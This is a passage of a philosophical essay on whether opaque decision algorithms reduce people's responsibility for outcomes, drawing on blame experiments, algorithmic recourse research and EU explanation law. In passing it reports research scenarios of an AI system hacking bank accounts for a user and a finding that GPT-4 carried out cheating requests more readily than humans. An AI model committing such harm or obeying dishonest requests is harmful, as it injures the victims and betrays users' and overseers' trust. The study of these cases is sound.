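That explanation also applies to Ben, who guessed that GOV-1 rewards languages. Once he decided to study them, his link to the job was as reliable as that of Ana, who knew this. The candidates who studied only cryptography were in a similar position once the topic was settled, yet the students still counted the earlier luck against them. This suggests that people would judge the reliability of Ben's link starting from his goal of getting the job, rather than from his decision to study languages, which is what Vaassen's argument requires.

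However, the comparison between one topic and two concerns steadiness, because the average chance of passing is the same. Vaassen's argument depends on the claim that people are less responsible for a success when their chance of it was lower. All the experiments that varied the success rate support this claim, but the people with better odds had also thrown a dart more accurately, shown more ability at free kicks or studied for two extra days. A candidate who studies longer may deserve more credit for the effort, regardless of how it affects the odds. None of the experiments lowered someone's chances by hiding information from them while leaving everything else the same.

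### Responsibility for failing

In the fourth experiment, the students also rated candidates who had failed. Candidates who had studied only algorithms, the wrong topic, got an average responsibility rating of 67.2, while those who had studied both topics got 46.9. If a less robust link reduced responsibility for failure as it does for success, the first group should have had the lower rating. The darts experiment gave a similar result. Players who had earned only one die had the least reliable link to winning, but participants held them more responsible for losing than they held players who had earned three.

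This is awkward for Vaassen, whose argument implies that an applicant with a poor chance of avoiding rejection is less at fault for it.

A defender can reply that the dart players could have aimed more carefully and the exam candidates could have studied both topics. But a GOV-1 applicant who has time for only one of ten kinds of preparation cannot protect herself against a wrong guess. The results would then fit the version of step 1 that asks how reliably a person could have avoided the outcome.

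The reply works better for darts than for the exam. Preparing for both topics was safer only in that the chance of passing did not depend on which topic came up. Before the exam, candidates who prepared for both were no more likely to pass than those who prepared for one, so a candidate who cared only about passing had no reason to prefer preparing for both. The students who held the gamblers more responsible were therefore not blaming them for taking worse odds.

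Participants may have been judging with hindsight. Once cryptography had come up, it was clear that the days spent on algorithms were wasted and that these candidates had gone into the exam with the same 30 percent chance as someone who had not studied. Causation ratings for failure followed the same pattern as responsibility ratings, at 67.2 for candidates who had studied the wrong topic and 36.6 for those who had studied both. For successes, the causation and responsibility ratings had shown opposite patterns.

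Another detail supports this explanation. Grinfeld and colleagues expected longer study to make candidates seem less responsible for failing even if they had picked the wrong topic, because from the candidate's point of view every extra day improved the odds. But longer study made only those who had studied both topics seem less responsible for failing. The students seem to have taken the candidate's point of view when judging success but not failure.

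The researchers propose a simpler explanation: people judge failure by reversing their judgment of success. If people give a candidate more credit for passing after covering both topics, they would also hold that candidate less responsible for failing. The researchers arrived at this explanation after the fact, having made no prediction about how the choice between one topic and two would affect responsibility for failure.

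If hindsight is the cause, rejected applicants may get more blame than they deserve. Once everyone knows that GOV-1 rewards languages, a year spent on mathematics looks like a mistake, even if nobody could have known better at the time. The exam results would then be evidence of how people are likely to treat such an applicant, but poor evidence that she is at fault.

### Lucky successes that do harm

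A candidate who fails an exam wanted to avoid that outcome, whereas the distant assassin wanted her victim to die. In experiments on deliberate harm, researchers have mostly asked people whether a lucky success was intentional, not how responsible the person was.

Knobe's *Intentional Action in Folk Psychology* (2003) reports four experiments on whether the moral qualities of an act affect whether people judge it intentional. In one pair of stories, a poor marksman's hand slips as he fires, but the bullet still hits what he was aiming at. Most participants denied that he hit a bullseye intentionally, but most said that he killed his aunt intentionally when he shot her for her money. This is a problem for Mele and Moser's requirement that intentional success come from suitably reliable skill or control, at least as an account of how people ordinarily use the word "intentionally".

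People still see more intention in immoral acts than in morally neutral ones when the acts succeed in a very strange way. Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney (2015) report this in *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance*, using the example of a gunman whose hand slips but whose bullet ricochets off a rock into the target.

These results suggest that luck matters less when the act is wrong. But someone can call a killing intentional and still think the killer less responsible because luck was involved. The psychologists David Pizarro, Eric Uhlmann and Paul Bloom asked about blame and praise directly in *Causal Deviance and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility* (2003). Across four studies, people gave less of both when an intention led to the intended outcome in an unusual way. So luck can reduce blame in cases like the one where a missed shot startles the pigs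 that trample the victim.

The distant assassin's shot was unlikely to succeed, but the bullet went where she aimed it. The evidence is therefore consistent with Bernstein's distinction between an unlikely success and one that comes about in a strange way.

Martin and Cushman (2016) raise the possibility that people excuse someone who lacked control partly because that person seems less of a cause of the harm, and not only because the harm seems less intended. This could help explain when luck reduces blame. A gunman whose victim died under a herd of pigs would get less blame because the pigs seem to have replaced him as the cause. The distant assassin would not get less blame for this reason, since nothing replaced her bullet as the cause.

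Reliability therefore probably matters more for credit than for blame when people judge deliberate acts. This comparison is indirect, because the football and exam experiments measured responsibility for harmless successes, while the work by Knobe and by Sousa and colleagues concerned intention. A direct test would present people with good and harmful successes that had the same odds and ask how responsible the person was for each. If it confirmed the difference, Vaassen could still say that opacity reduces the credit successful applicants deserve, but he would have more trouble using the same principle to excuse someone who used an opaque system to do harm.

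### Blame when an algorithm takes part

Several experiments have tested whom people blame when an AI system causes harm. In the first of three studies in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), 209 people read about Taylor, whom a company's AI system had rejected for a job as a software developer. One group read that the system gave no explanation, another that it cited her lack of experience, and a third that it cited her being a woman.

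An explanation did not by itself change how much people blamed the system, its developer or the company. A discriminatory explanation led people to blame the developer and the company more, but not the system. Two further studies, with 406 and 538 participants, found much the same pattern with a hospital system that gave an urgent patient low priority.

These results do not clearly count against Baum and colleagues' argument that an explanation can take away the excuse of a decision-maker like Herbert. In Lima and colleagues' stories, nobody reviews the explanation before the decision takes effect, so it does not give anyone more control. Even if someone had reviewed it, a neutral explanation would have given them little reason to step in. Participants who read the discriminatory explanation learned that Taylor had suffered discrimination, while those who read no explanation could not know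 whether she had. The first group may have blamed people more because they were judging a worse wrong. A test of Baum and colleagues' argument would have to include the same discrimination in every version and vary only whether Herbert could have known about it.

In the third study, Lima and colleagues also told some participants that the hospital's system had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. Matthias thought this kind of learning could free a manufacturer from blame. The description had no significant effect on blame, but it barely changed how much control participants thought the developer had. The result therefore does not show how people would assign blame if they believed that developers had lost control.

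Participants who mentioned the system's programming in their explanations tended to blame the developer more, and those who mentioned its use tended to blame the company or hospital more. This fits the idea that blame follows perceived control, although people may also look for control in whomever they already want to blame.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much a user left to an AI system. About 160 people read one of three versions of a story in which the system takes money by hacking bank accounts. They rated the user and the system from 0 to 100.

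| What the user decides | Blame for the user | Blame for the system | How far the user could foresee the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking banks | 86.7 | 47.4 | 81.0 |
| To make money, leaving the means to the system | 49.7 | 73.7 | 42.3 |
| Neither the goal nor the means | 49.4 | 73.2 | 41.3 |

Participants put much less blame on users who left the means to the system, and also thought these users were less able to foresee the hacking. Vaassen would expect this, and so would Baum and colleagues. However, the first user asked for a crime and the second did not, so the difference may be due to what they intended. The second and third users are easier to compare because neither asked for anything illegal. Only one of them set the goal, but participants blamed them almost equally, perhaps because neither had much control over whether the system would hack a bank.

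Carro and Lagnado contrast the first user's high rating with an earlier study in which one person told another to do something harmful. Participants in that study generally saw the person who carried out the order as the real cause. When an AI system carried out the order, participants saw the person who gave it as more of a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought the system, unlike a person, could not depart from its instructions. If so, people who expect a machine to follow its instructions may hold its user more responsible, as a theory based on reliability predicts. There is some reason to see machines this way, since Köbis and colleagues found that GPT-4 carried out far more requests to cheat than human assistants did.

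Other results from the same research suggest another explanation, that people may be reluctant to treat a machine as the main cause when a human has also done wrong. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, participants saw the human as more of a cause than the AI system even when both did the same thing. Adding the developer to the story also made the user seem less of a cause, which reliability does not obviously explain.

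Studies that change several features at once are harder to interpret. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026) compared three arrangements for making a legal decision with AI, each of which led to a bad outcome. The arrangements differed in what the AI did, how much authority the human had and how many opportunities there were to intervene, so any difference in perceived responsibility could come from any of these features or a combination of them.

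People may also blame somebody because they think somebody must bear the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 mock jurors divided fault for harms involving generative AI. In one case, scammers faked a kidnapping with a voice cloned from the victim's TikTok videos. About 36 percent of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Depending on the method of calculation, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 percent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI.

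The victim gained no control between the first answer and the second, so a change in reliability cannot explain this shift. But the shares had to add up to 100 percent, so jurors could not leave any fault unassigned. To find out whether people recognise responsibility gaps, researchers would have to let participants say that nobody is to blame.

### Separating ignorance from bad odds

None of these experiments compares someone who knows how to reach a goal with someone who has to guess but has the same chance of success. A version of the exam story could do this. Suppose candidates have time to study only one of two topics, and nobody can pass without studying the right one. All of them study equally hard, sit the same exam and have an 80 percent chance of passing if they chose correctly. One candidate knows which topic to study, but the company has room for only half of those who pass and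 chooses them by lot.

| Candidate | Chance of studying the right topic | Chance of passing after that | Chance of a job after passing | Overall chance of a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the topic | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Knows the topic but faces a lottery | 100% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Guesses the topic | 50% | 80% | 100% | 40% |

All three candidates get the job, and each participant rates how responsible one of them is for getting it. If people judge responsibility by the overall odds of success, they will rate the guesser and the lottery winner equally, and both below the candidate who knew the topic and faced no lottery. If they judge it by the odds once a candidate has chosen what to study, they will rate the guesser the same as the one who knew the topic, because both had an 80 percent chance at that point. If they rate the guesser below the lottery winner, not knowing what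 to study reduces judged responsibility by more than its effect on the odds can explain.

The last result would support the version of step 1 that distinguished Ana from Carl, the overconfident guesser, by requiring a connection that would hold even if the criteria changed. Unlike the guesser, the lottery winner has such a connection in the exam, because she would have studied the other topic if it had been the right one.

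A second set of stories could describe candidates who guess the wrong topic and fail. Since nobody has time to cover both topics, participants could not blame the candidates for refusing a safer option. If participants still rated them as highly responsible, hindsight would be a more likely explanation of the results in the earlier exam experiment. Another story could describe a candidate who could have looked up the topic but did not bother. Comparing this candidate with one the company hid the topic from would show whether people excuse ignorance only when the person is not at fault for it.

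The same design would work for harm. One poisoner has two identical bottles, does not know which contains the poison, and happens to pick the poisoned one. Another knows which bottle to use, but the victim chooses at random between a poisoned glass and a harmless one. Each plan has a 50 percent chance of killing the victim, and both succeed. If participants blame the two poisoners equally but give the exam guesser less credit than the lottery winner, then not knowing the means affects credit but not blame.

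The samples would need to be larger than the 20 students in the first exam experiment. Lima and colleagues calculated that they needed 67 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. By that standard, comparing the three candidates who get the job would require about 200 participants. Showing that two ratings are practically equal would require even more.

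### What ordinary judgments can show

Step 1 is a claim about when praise and blame are fitting, and people may be wrong about that, so even a clear result from such an experiment would not settle whether step 1 is true. The result would still matter, because Usher and his critics both rely on judgments about cases. If almost everyone who heard about the distant assassin blamed her in full, a defender of step 1 would have to explain why they were all mistaken. If people were evenly divided, neither side could treat its own judgment as obvious.

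The word "responsible" is ambiguous. In the exam experiments, a student who calls a candidate responsible for failing may mean that the candidate deserves blame, or only that the candidate's choices strongly influenced the result. Lima and colleagues deliberately let participants decide what blame meant, while Nguyen and colleagues taught theirs a legal idea of fault. The results of such studies may therefore not be about the same thing, and only some of them are about responsibility in Vaassen's sense.

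Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, argues that without an agreed theory of what it takes to master a concept, nobody can determine what experiments like Knobe's reveal about it. For example, people may call the marksman's killing of his aunt intentional because their concept of intentional action does not require skill when the act is wrong. Or their concept may always require skill, and they ignore the requirement because they are angry with him. The percentage who call the killing intentional could be the same either way.

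Björnsson and Persson are more optimistic that a theory of how people make judgments of responsibility can help separate sound judgments from mistaken ones. They note that these judgments change with how emotional a story is, how concretely it describes the act and whether it takes place in our world or an imaginary one.

Björnsson and Persson's idea that praise and blame serve to shape motives suggests a way to interpret the exam results. Holding candidates responsible for betting on one topic might teach others to spread their effort. Holding GOV-1's applicants responsible for a wrong guess would teach them very little, since they would have to guess again next time. If they are right, we should expect people to be more forgiving when a system hides its criteria and makes it impossible to prepare for everything. Their theory could be right about how people judge even if people forgive too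 easily.

Researchers could also test which judgments people keep after reflection. Pizarro and colleagues' last experiment suggested that people reduce blame for strange causal routes because of a gut feeling rather than deliberation. If so, the reduction supports step 1 less than it first appears to. A similar test for failure could show participants two applicants who guessed different topics for equally good reasons, one of whom was hired and one rejected, and ask whether the rejected applicant had done anything that the other had not. Participants who answered no and then lowered their rating of her responsibility would be correcting for the hindsight that may have shaped the exam results.

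## Whether explanations restore the link

If people are less responsible for a system's decisions because they don't know how to affect them, telling them how should make them more responsible. Computer scientists have worked on such explanations for about a decade. They call the steps someone can take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one "recourse", and they have measured how often advice about it works. If the advice seldom works, the explanation does little to connect the person's intention with the outcome.

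### A loan refused

The usual tool is the counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. It has the form "with X changed, the answer would have been yes". Given a person's details x and a decision system M, it picks the nearest set of details x′ that would have succeeded:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to M(x′) = 1

Here d is a measure of distance and M(x′) = 1 means approval.

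Suppose a bank scores applicants by adding their income to twice their savings and subtracting their debts, all in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores at least 34. Maya earns £30,000, has saved £4,000 and owes £10,000, so her score is 30 + 8 − 10 = 28. The bank could truthfully tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £6,000 more, saved £3,000 more or owed £6,000 less. If the explanation gives the smallest change in pounds, it will mention her savings. But the result of acting on an explanation depends on how she makes the change.

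| What changes before Maya applies again | Points | Loan? |
|---|---|---|
| £6,000 less debt, everything else the same | 34 | Yes |
| £6,000 less debt, repaid with her £4,000 savings and a £2,000 gift | 26 | No |
| £6,000 more income, everything else the same | 34 | Yes |
| £4,000 more income, which lets her save another £1,000 | 34 | Yes |

If Maya empties her savings account to reduce her debt, she ends up further from the loan than before. The explanation about income, by contrast, overstates the raise she needs. Both explanations are true, but each describes a change in one fact while the others stay fixed, and changing one part of Maya's finances changes others. According to *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), Karimi and colleagues made this point in 2021, when they argued that counterfactual explanations give people a target but not the steps to reach it.

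*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) accordingly separates the question "why was I rejected?" from "what should I do?". To answer the second, an adviser needs to know how a person's circumstances affect one another as well as how the system works. "Causal recourse" looks for the cheapest action *a* that is likely enough to succeed once its side effects have played out:

minimise c(x, a) subject to Pr(approval | x, do(a)) ≥ t

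Here c is the cost of the action to the person, do(a) means that the person carries out the action, and t is the chance of success that the adviser aims for. The formula uses a probability because some influences are unobserved. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the example of a student who retakes an exam. The hidden factors behind the first result, such as the student's state of mind that day, may be different the second time.

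### One true reason among several

Maya needed to change only one thing, but under many official rules any one of several facts is enough for a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States that has more than $100,000 in assets and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact disqualifies it. A language model that has read the rules and the application explains that the family's assets are above the limit. This is correct, but if the family brings its assets below the limit and reapplies, the housing authority will refuse it because of the home.

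An explanation can help someone reverse a refusal only if changing the facts it mentions could remove every reason sufficient for that refusal. When the reasons have no fact in common, citing only one of them is never enough. Arunkumar studied seven sets of rules, including American rules on food assistance and student aid. In six of them, no explanation citing just one reason would have been enough in at least 95 percent of the refusals that had two or more reasons.

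Arunkumar then asked 20 language models to explain refusals and checked whether any change to the facts they cited could have reversed the decision. When there were several reasons, the leading commercial models passed this test 92 to 99 percent of the time, and open models of up to 21 billion parameters passed it 23 to 70 percent. The test is lenient, because an explanation can pass by citing the right facts even if it doesn't propose a change that works. When 13 models, mostly small ones, wrote directly to the applicant, following their advice exactly would have succeeded in only 8 to 56 percent of cases.

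The family is in much the same position as the invented job applicant who knew only one of the two qualities an employer required. Asking for every rule behind the refusal raised the success rate of the weaker open models by 14 to 61 percentage points, but it cannot help everyone. Under the housing rules, 86 percent of the possible refusals with several reasons (counted as combinations of facts, not real applicants) included facts that were enough to disqualify the applicant and that nobody could reasonably be told to change. A good explanation could save such people wasted effort, but it would not give them any control over the decision.

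### When the model changes

Even complete advice can go out of date. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a lender that tells someone to raise her credit score by 50 points. This could take her months, and by then the lender may have a new model. Researchers have therefore developed "robust" recourse, which recommends the smallest change that would probably still succeed after an update:

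minimise d(x, x′) subject to Pr(M′(x′) = 1) ≥ p

M′ is a model picked at random from those that might replace M. A higher p makes the link between following the advice and getting the loan more reliable, but it usually demands more of the applicant. Ganesh and colleagues also show that a higher p pushes people towards the profile of the typical successful applicant. This particularly burdens minorities, whose easiest route to approval may be different.

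They object to the assumption that applicants should bear the whole burden of keeping advice valid. A lender that updates its model can often choose among several equally accurate ones, so it could choose one under which its earlier advice still works. If it could have done this without losing accuracy but did not, an applicant who followed its advice exactly is hardly at fault for the second refusal.

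Conditions can also change predictably between two applications. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that such trends can make both standard and robust advice fail, and that advisers can partly correct for them by forecasting them from past data.

### When many people follow the same advice

Advice that would work for one person may fail when everyone follows it. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) describes four people competing for two places. The system accepts the two with the highest scores and tells the others that the pass mark was 0.51. Both raise their scores to about 0.51 and reapply, but two newcomers also apply, and one of them has a higher score. That leaves only one place for the two people who did what the system recommended. In larger simulations, only about 40 percent of those who followed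 the standard advice and reapplied got a place.

A system can make its advice more reliable by setting a higher target, but fewer people will reach it. Suppose half of rejected applicants can reach the old pass mark and 40 percent of those then get in, for an overall success rate of 20 percent. If the system sets a target that only 20 percent of rejected applicants can reach, and 95 percent of those get in, the overall rate is 19 percent. The advice is much more reliable for people who manage to follow it, but an applicant who sets out to follow it is no more likely to get in.

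Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, found that telling rejected applicants to aim for the old pass mark was barely better than telling them nothing. The people accepted the first time are still at or above that mark, so anyone who just reaches it ranks behind them. Jabbari therefore designed advice that allows for the rise in the mark. In a simulation with German credit data, 20.9 percent of the applicants first rejected got in when half of those who received this advice followed it, and 31.2 percent got in when all of them did. Doubling the number who followed the advice therefore raised the number who succeeded by only about half. The number of places also limits success, since a system that accepts 40 percent of applicants has room for at most two-thirds of the 60 percent it rejected, and only if everyone it first accepted loses their place.

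These applicants now know the means to success, so they resemble the candidate in the proposed exam experiment who knows which topic to study but faces a lottery for the job. An explanation that leaves the odds of success low restores very little responsibility if responsibility depends only on those overall odds, but it may restore a good deal if knowing the means also matters in itself.

Advice can also destroy the pattern it relies on. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that uses a model to choose software engineers for interview. The model favours people with a master's degree or a busy record on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, many will use tools that post trivial changes every day. Activity then no longer indicates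 skill, and the next version of the model no longer uses it. A master's degree is likely to remain a sign of skill, because studying for one makes people better engineers.

### The Alien Zoo

The simulations rely on assumptions about how people respond to advice. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) introduces an online game for testing whether explanations help real people reach a goal. Players feed a pack of creatures called shubs, choosing up to six leaves of each of five plants. A hidden rule determines whether the pack grows or shrinks. The game lasts 12 rounds, and after every second round players see a summary of their last two choices. In the experiments, a randomly chosen group also saw counterfactual explanations, which showed what they could have fed the shubs for a better result.

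In the first experiment, with 39 people, three plants mattered. More leaves of one plant helped, up to five, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves of a second plant and at least four of a third. Each pack started with 20 shubs and could not fall below two. Every player without explanations ended with two. Players with explanations improved and were clearly ahead from the ninth round. In the second experiment, with 43 people, only two plants mattered. Some players without explanations now learned the rule, but those with explanations were ahead from the fifth round.

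These results support the idea behind step 2 of Vaassen's argument, that people who know how to reach a goal reach it more reliably. Like someone who keeps applying to GOV-1, the players without explanations knew what they had tried and how it had turned out, but not what would have worked better.

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, compared two kinds of explanation by having 74 people play a version of the game. One group saw the smallest change that would have produced a better result. The other saw only alternatives that appeared in the system's training data, which the researchers had expected to be more helpful. The first group did better, with a clear difference in the last two rounds, but its members were no better at identifying the plants that mattered. Like the applicant who did whatever her coach told her, they had gained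 control without gaining much knowledge that they could put into words.

A third study, *For Better or Worse* (2023), tested 161 people and found that explanations showing a better outcome than the player's own helped more than those showing a worse one.

Learning from explanations is much easier in the game than it would be with a lender or an employer. The game's rule never changes, players do not compete for places, and they can carry out any suggestion perfectly and try again within seconds. Kuhl and colleagues note that earlier studies found no benefit from counterfactual explanations, and suggest that their own players learned because they could act on the feedback immediately. If so, people may learn much less from an explanation in a rejection letter, since they might not be able to test it for a year.

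### What a useful explanation would contain

Vaassen wants people to know which changes in an application go with changes in the decision across the circumstances in which the system will operate. A Twitter name without numbers might raise the chance of a job by 0.02 percent for white women with a foreign law degree and have no effect for anyone else. Few people would gain from knowing this. It would be much more useful to know that applicants without a university degree almost never get the job.

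Vaassen also thinks an explanation should suit the person who receives it. The change an algorithm counts as smallest may not be the easiest to make. Finding a better-paid job may be easier than moving to a different postcode for one person and harder for another. He therefore suggests offering a range of realistic options. The applicant would also need to know whether one of them is enough, as it was for Maya, or whether all of them are needed, as they were for the family with too many assets and a home.

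The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected in 2019 to methods that explain an opaque system after the fact. These methods give a simplified account of how the system reached a decision, which may leave out what mattered or present a correlation as a cause. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) recounts her example of maps that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classification. The maps do not show what the system did with those parts, so they can give people a false sense of understanding. For important decisions, Rudin recommends models simple enough to understand directly.

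Vaassen replies that any explanation of an event leaves out a great deal. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether a method reliably gives correct explanations in the setting where people rely on it. Researchers would have to test this case by case.

His reply works best for counterfactual explanations that someone has checked. If the bank reruns Maya's application with £3,000 more in savings and the system approves it, the explanation is correct for that application under the current model. Rudin's worry is more serious when the explanation comes from something other than the system. Arunkumar found that one of the best open models always gave housing applicants a possible way out when it could read the rules, but did so only 15 percent of the time when it could not. The objection also matters more for decision-makers such as Herbert, the personnel manager, who must judge a system's reasons,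 than for applicants, who only need to know what would change the result.

### What European law requires

In 2022 Vaassen doubted that European law would give people explanations they could use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to information about the "logic" of certain automated decisions. He considered this right vague and worried that an organisation could avoid it by giving a human a minor role in the decision. The EU's draft AI Act required transparency towards organisations using AI, but the people affected would learn only that an AI system had been involved.

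The law has since moved in the direction he wanted. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the GDPR entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have led to a different result could be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

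Article 86 of the AI Act, which legislators added after the draft that Vaassen criticised, gives rights directly to affected people. A person can ask a deployer to explain a system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment, education and credit scoring, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies even when a human makes the final choice, so it could cover April, whom Herbert rejected on a system's recommendation.

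It is unclear when people can rely on Article 86. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems in these fields to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its original date may still stand. However, it covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk, and a deployer could argue that no system has that status until the postponed rules apply.

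The court's ruling gives people more to act on than Article 86 does. An employer might satisfy Article 86 by telling an applicant that a system ranked her low, mainly for lack of experience, without saying how much more experience she would need. Under the ruling, she might learn what would have changed her score. But that might be something she cannot change, such as her age. The ruling also does not require a company to keep its model the same while she acts on the explanation.

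Both rights also arise only after a decision, but Vaassen's student needs to know years before applying what GOV-1 rewards. Publishing the criteria would help the student more than explaining individual rejections.

### Gaming

Publishing criteria also creates problems. Vaassen imagines students learning that GOV-1 rewards membership of a debating club. Many join only to improve their applications, so the clubs become worse at teaching people to argue, and the government learns less about a candidate from membership. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* gives a simpler example, in which a university takes the number of books in an applicant's home as a sign of academic ability, and a family could buy 1,000 books without reading them.

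If the trick works dependably, there is a reliable link between the family's intention and the offer of a place. By step 1, the applicant can then be responsible for getting in, but this does not make her responsible for having the ability that the books were supposed to indicate. An explanation can therefore give people more control over a decision while making the decision worse.

Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding a lender's rule can raise its error rate, so secrecy is not an obvious solution. König and colleagues favour recommending only changes that would make the person better qualified. In their analysis, such advice also tends to stay valid after the company retrains its model, so it can serve both accuracy and applicants. But some systems are accurate because they rely on signs of ability that do not make anyone more able. Their owners may have to either drop useful information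 or leave applicants with no worthwhile change to make.

Vaassen mentions two further drawbacks. If GOV-1 favours graduates of expensive private universities, publishing that fact would mainly help people who can afford the fees. Organisations that must explain every decision to non-experts may also stop relying on good reasons that only experts can appreciate, or stop using accurate systems that detect patterns nobody can follow.

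### Blame for people who had an explanation

If an explanation really gives applicants control, they lose an excuse for not preparing, which seems fair.

Lima and colleagues argue that a counterfactual explanation can falsely suggest that affected people controlled the result, and so shift blame onto them from the developers. In their example, a loan applicant learns that she was rejected for lack of collateral, but she can't act on that if she has no property to offer. Developers choose what an explanation contains, so they could also use one deliberately to draw attention away from their own decisions.

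The success rates in recourse research make this worry more concrete. The family that reduced its assets and an applicant who reached last year's pass mark would both have failed despite following an accurate explanation. An onlooker who knew only that they had received an explanation might conclude they had not tried hard enough. A fair judgement would depend on what the explanation enabled them to do, including whether they could afford to do it.

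Lima and colleagues also predict that people will blame a system more if it gives reasons, because reasons make it seem like an intentional agent. Their later experiments on blame did not support this prediction or settle whether explanations shift blame onto applicants. To test whether explanations have that effect, researchers could describe three rejected applicants, one given useful advice, one given useless advice and one given none, and ask how much each is to blame for the rejection.

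### Whether anyone is owed an explanation

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations. She bases this right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent and pursue one's own interests when dealing with institutions that have power over one's life. Before a decision, people need to know the rules so that they can choose how to act. Afterwards, they need to know how the institution applied the rules so that they can challenge mistakes. The first need is very close to that of Vaassen's student.

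Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg disagree, arguing in *No Right to an Explanation* that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. The evidence on recourse gives them some support. If only 40 percent of people who follow a piece of advice succeed, it is hard to argue that they had a right to it because of the control it gave them. Some aims of an explanation can also be met without telling the applicant how the system works. An independent audit can uncover discrimination, and a second review can correct a mistake.

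But neither an audit nor a second review would tell the student what to study. The failures of recourse advice may be a reason to demand better explanations rather than none. Better explanations would give every ground for refusal and some assurance that the criteria will last. They would take more work to provide, and how much an institution owes people presumably depends on what is at stake. A government that controls entry to a whole career has more to justify than a shop that refuses someone a store card.

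Vaassen values transparency as a means to autonomy and accepts that other goods can outweigh it. His argument therefore gives no reason to demand an explanation that nobody can use. It also does not imply that keeping criteria secret is always wrong, since a deployer may have good reason to prevent gaming. But a deployer that keeps its criteria secret, even for a good reason, is in a poor position to tell rejected applicants that they should have prepared better.
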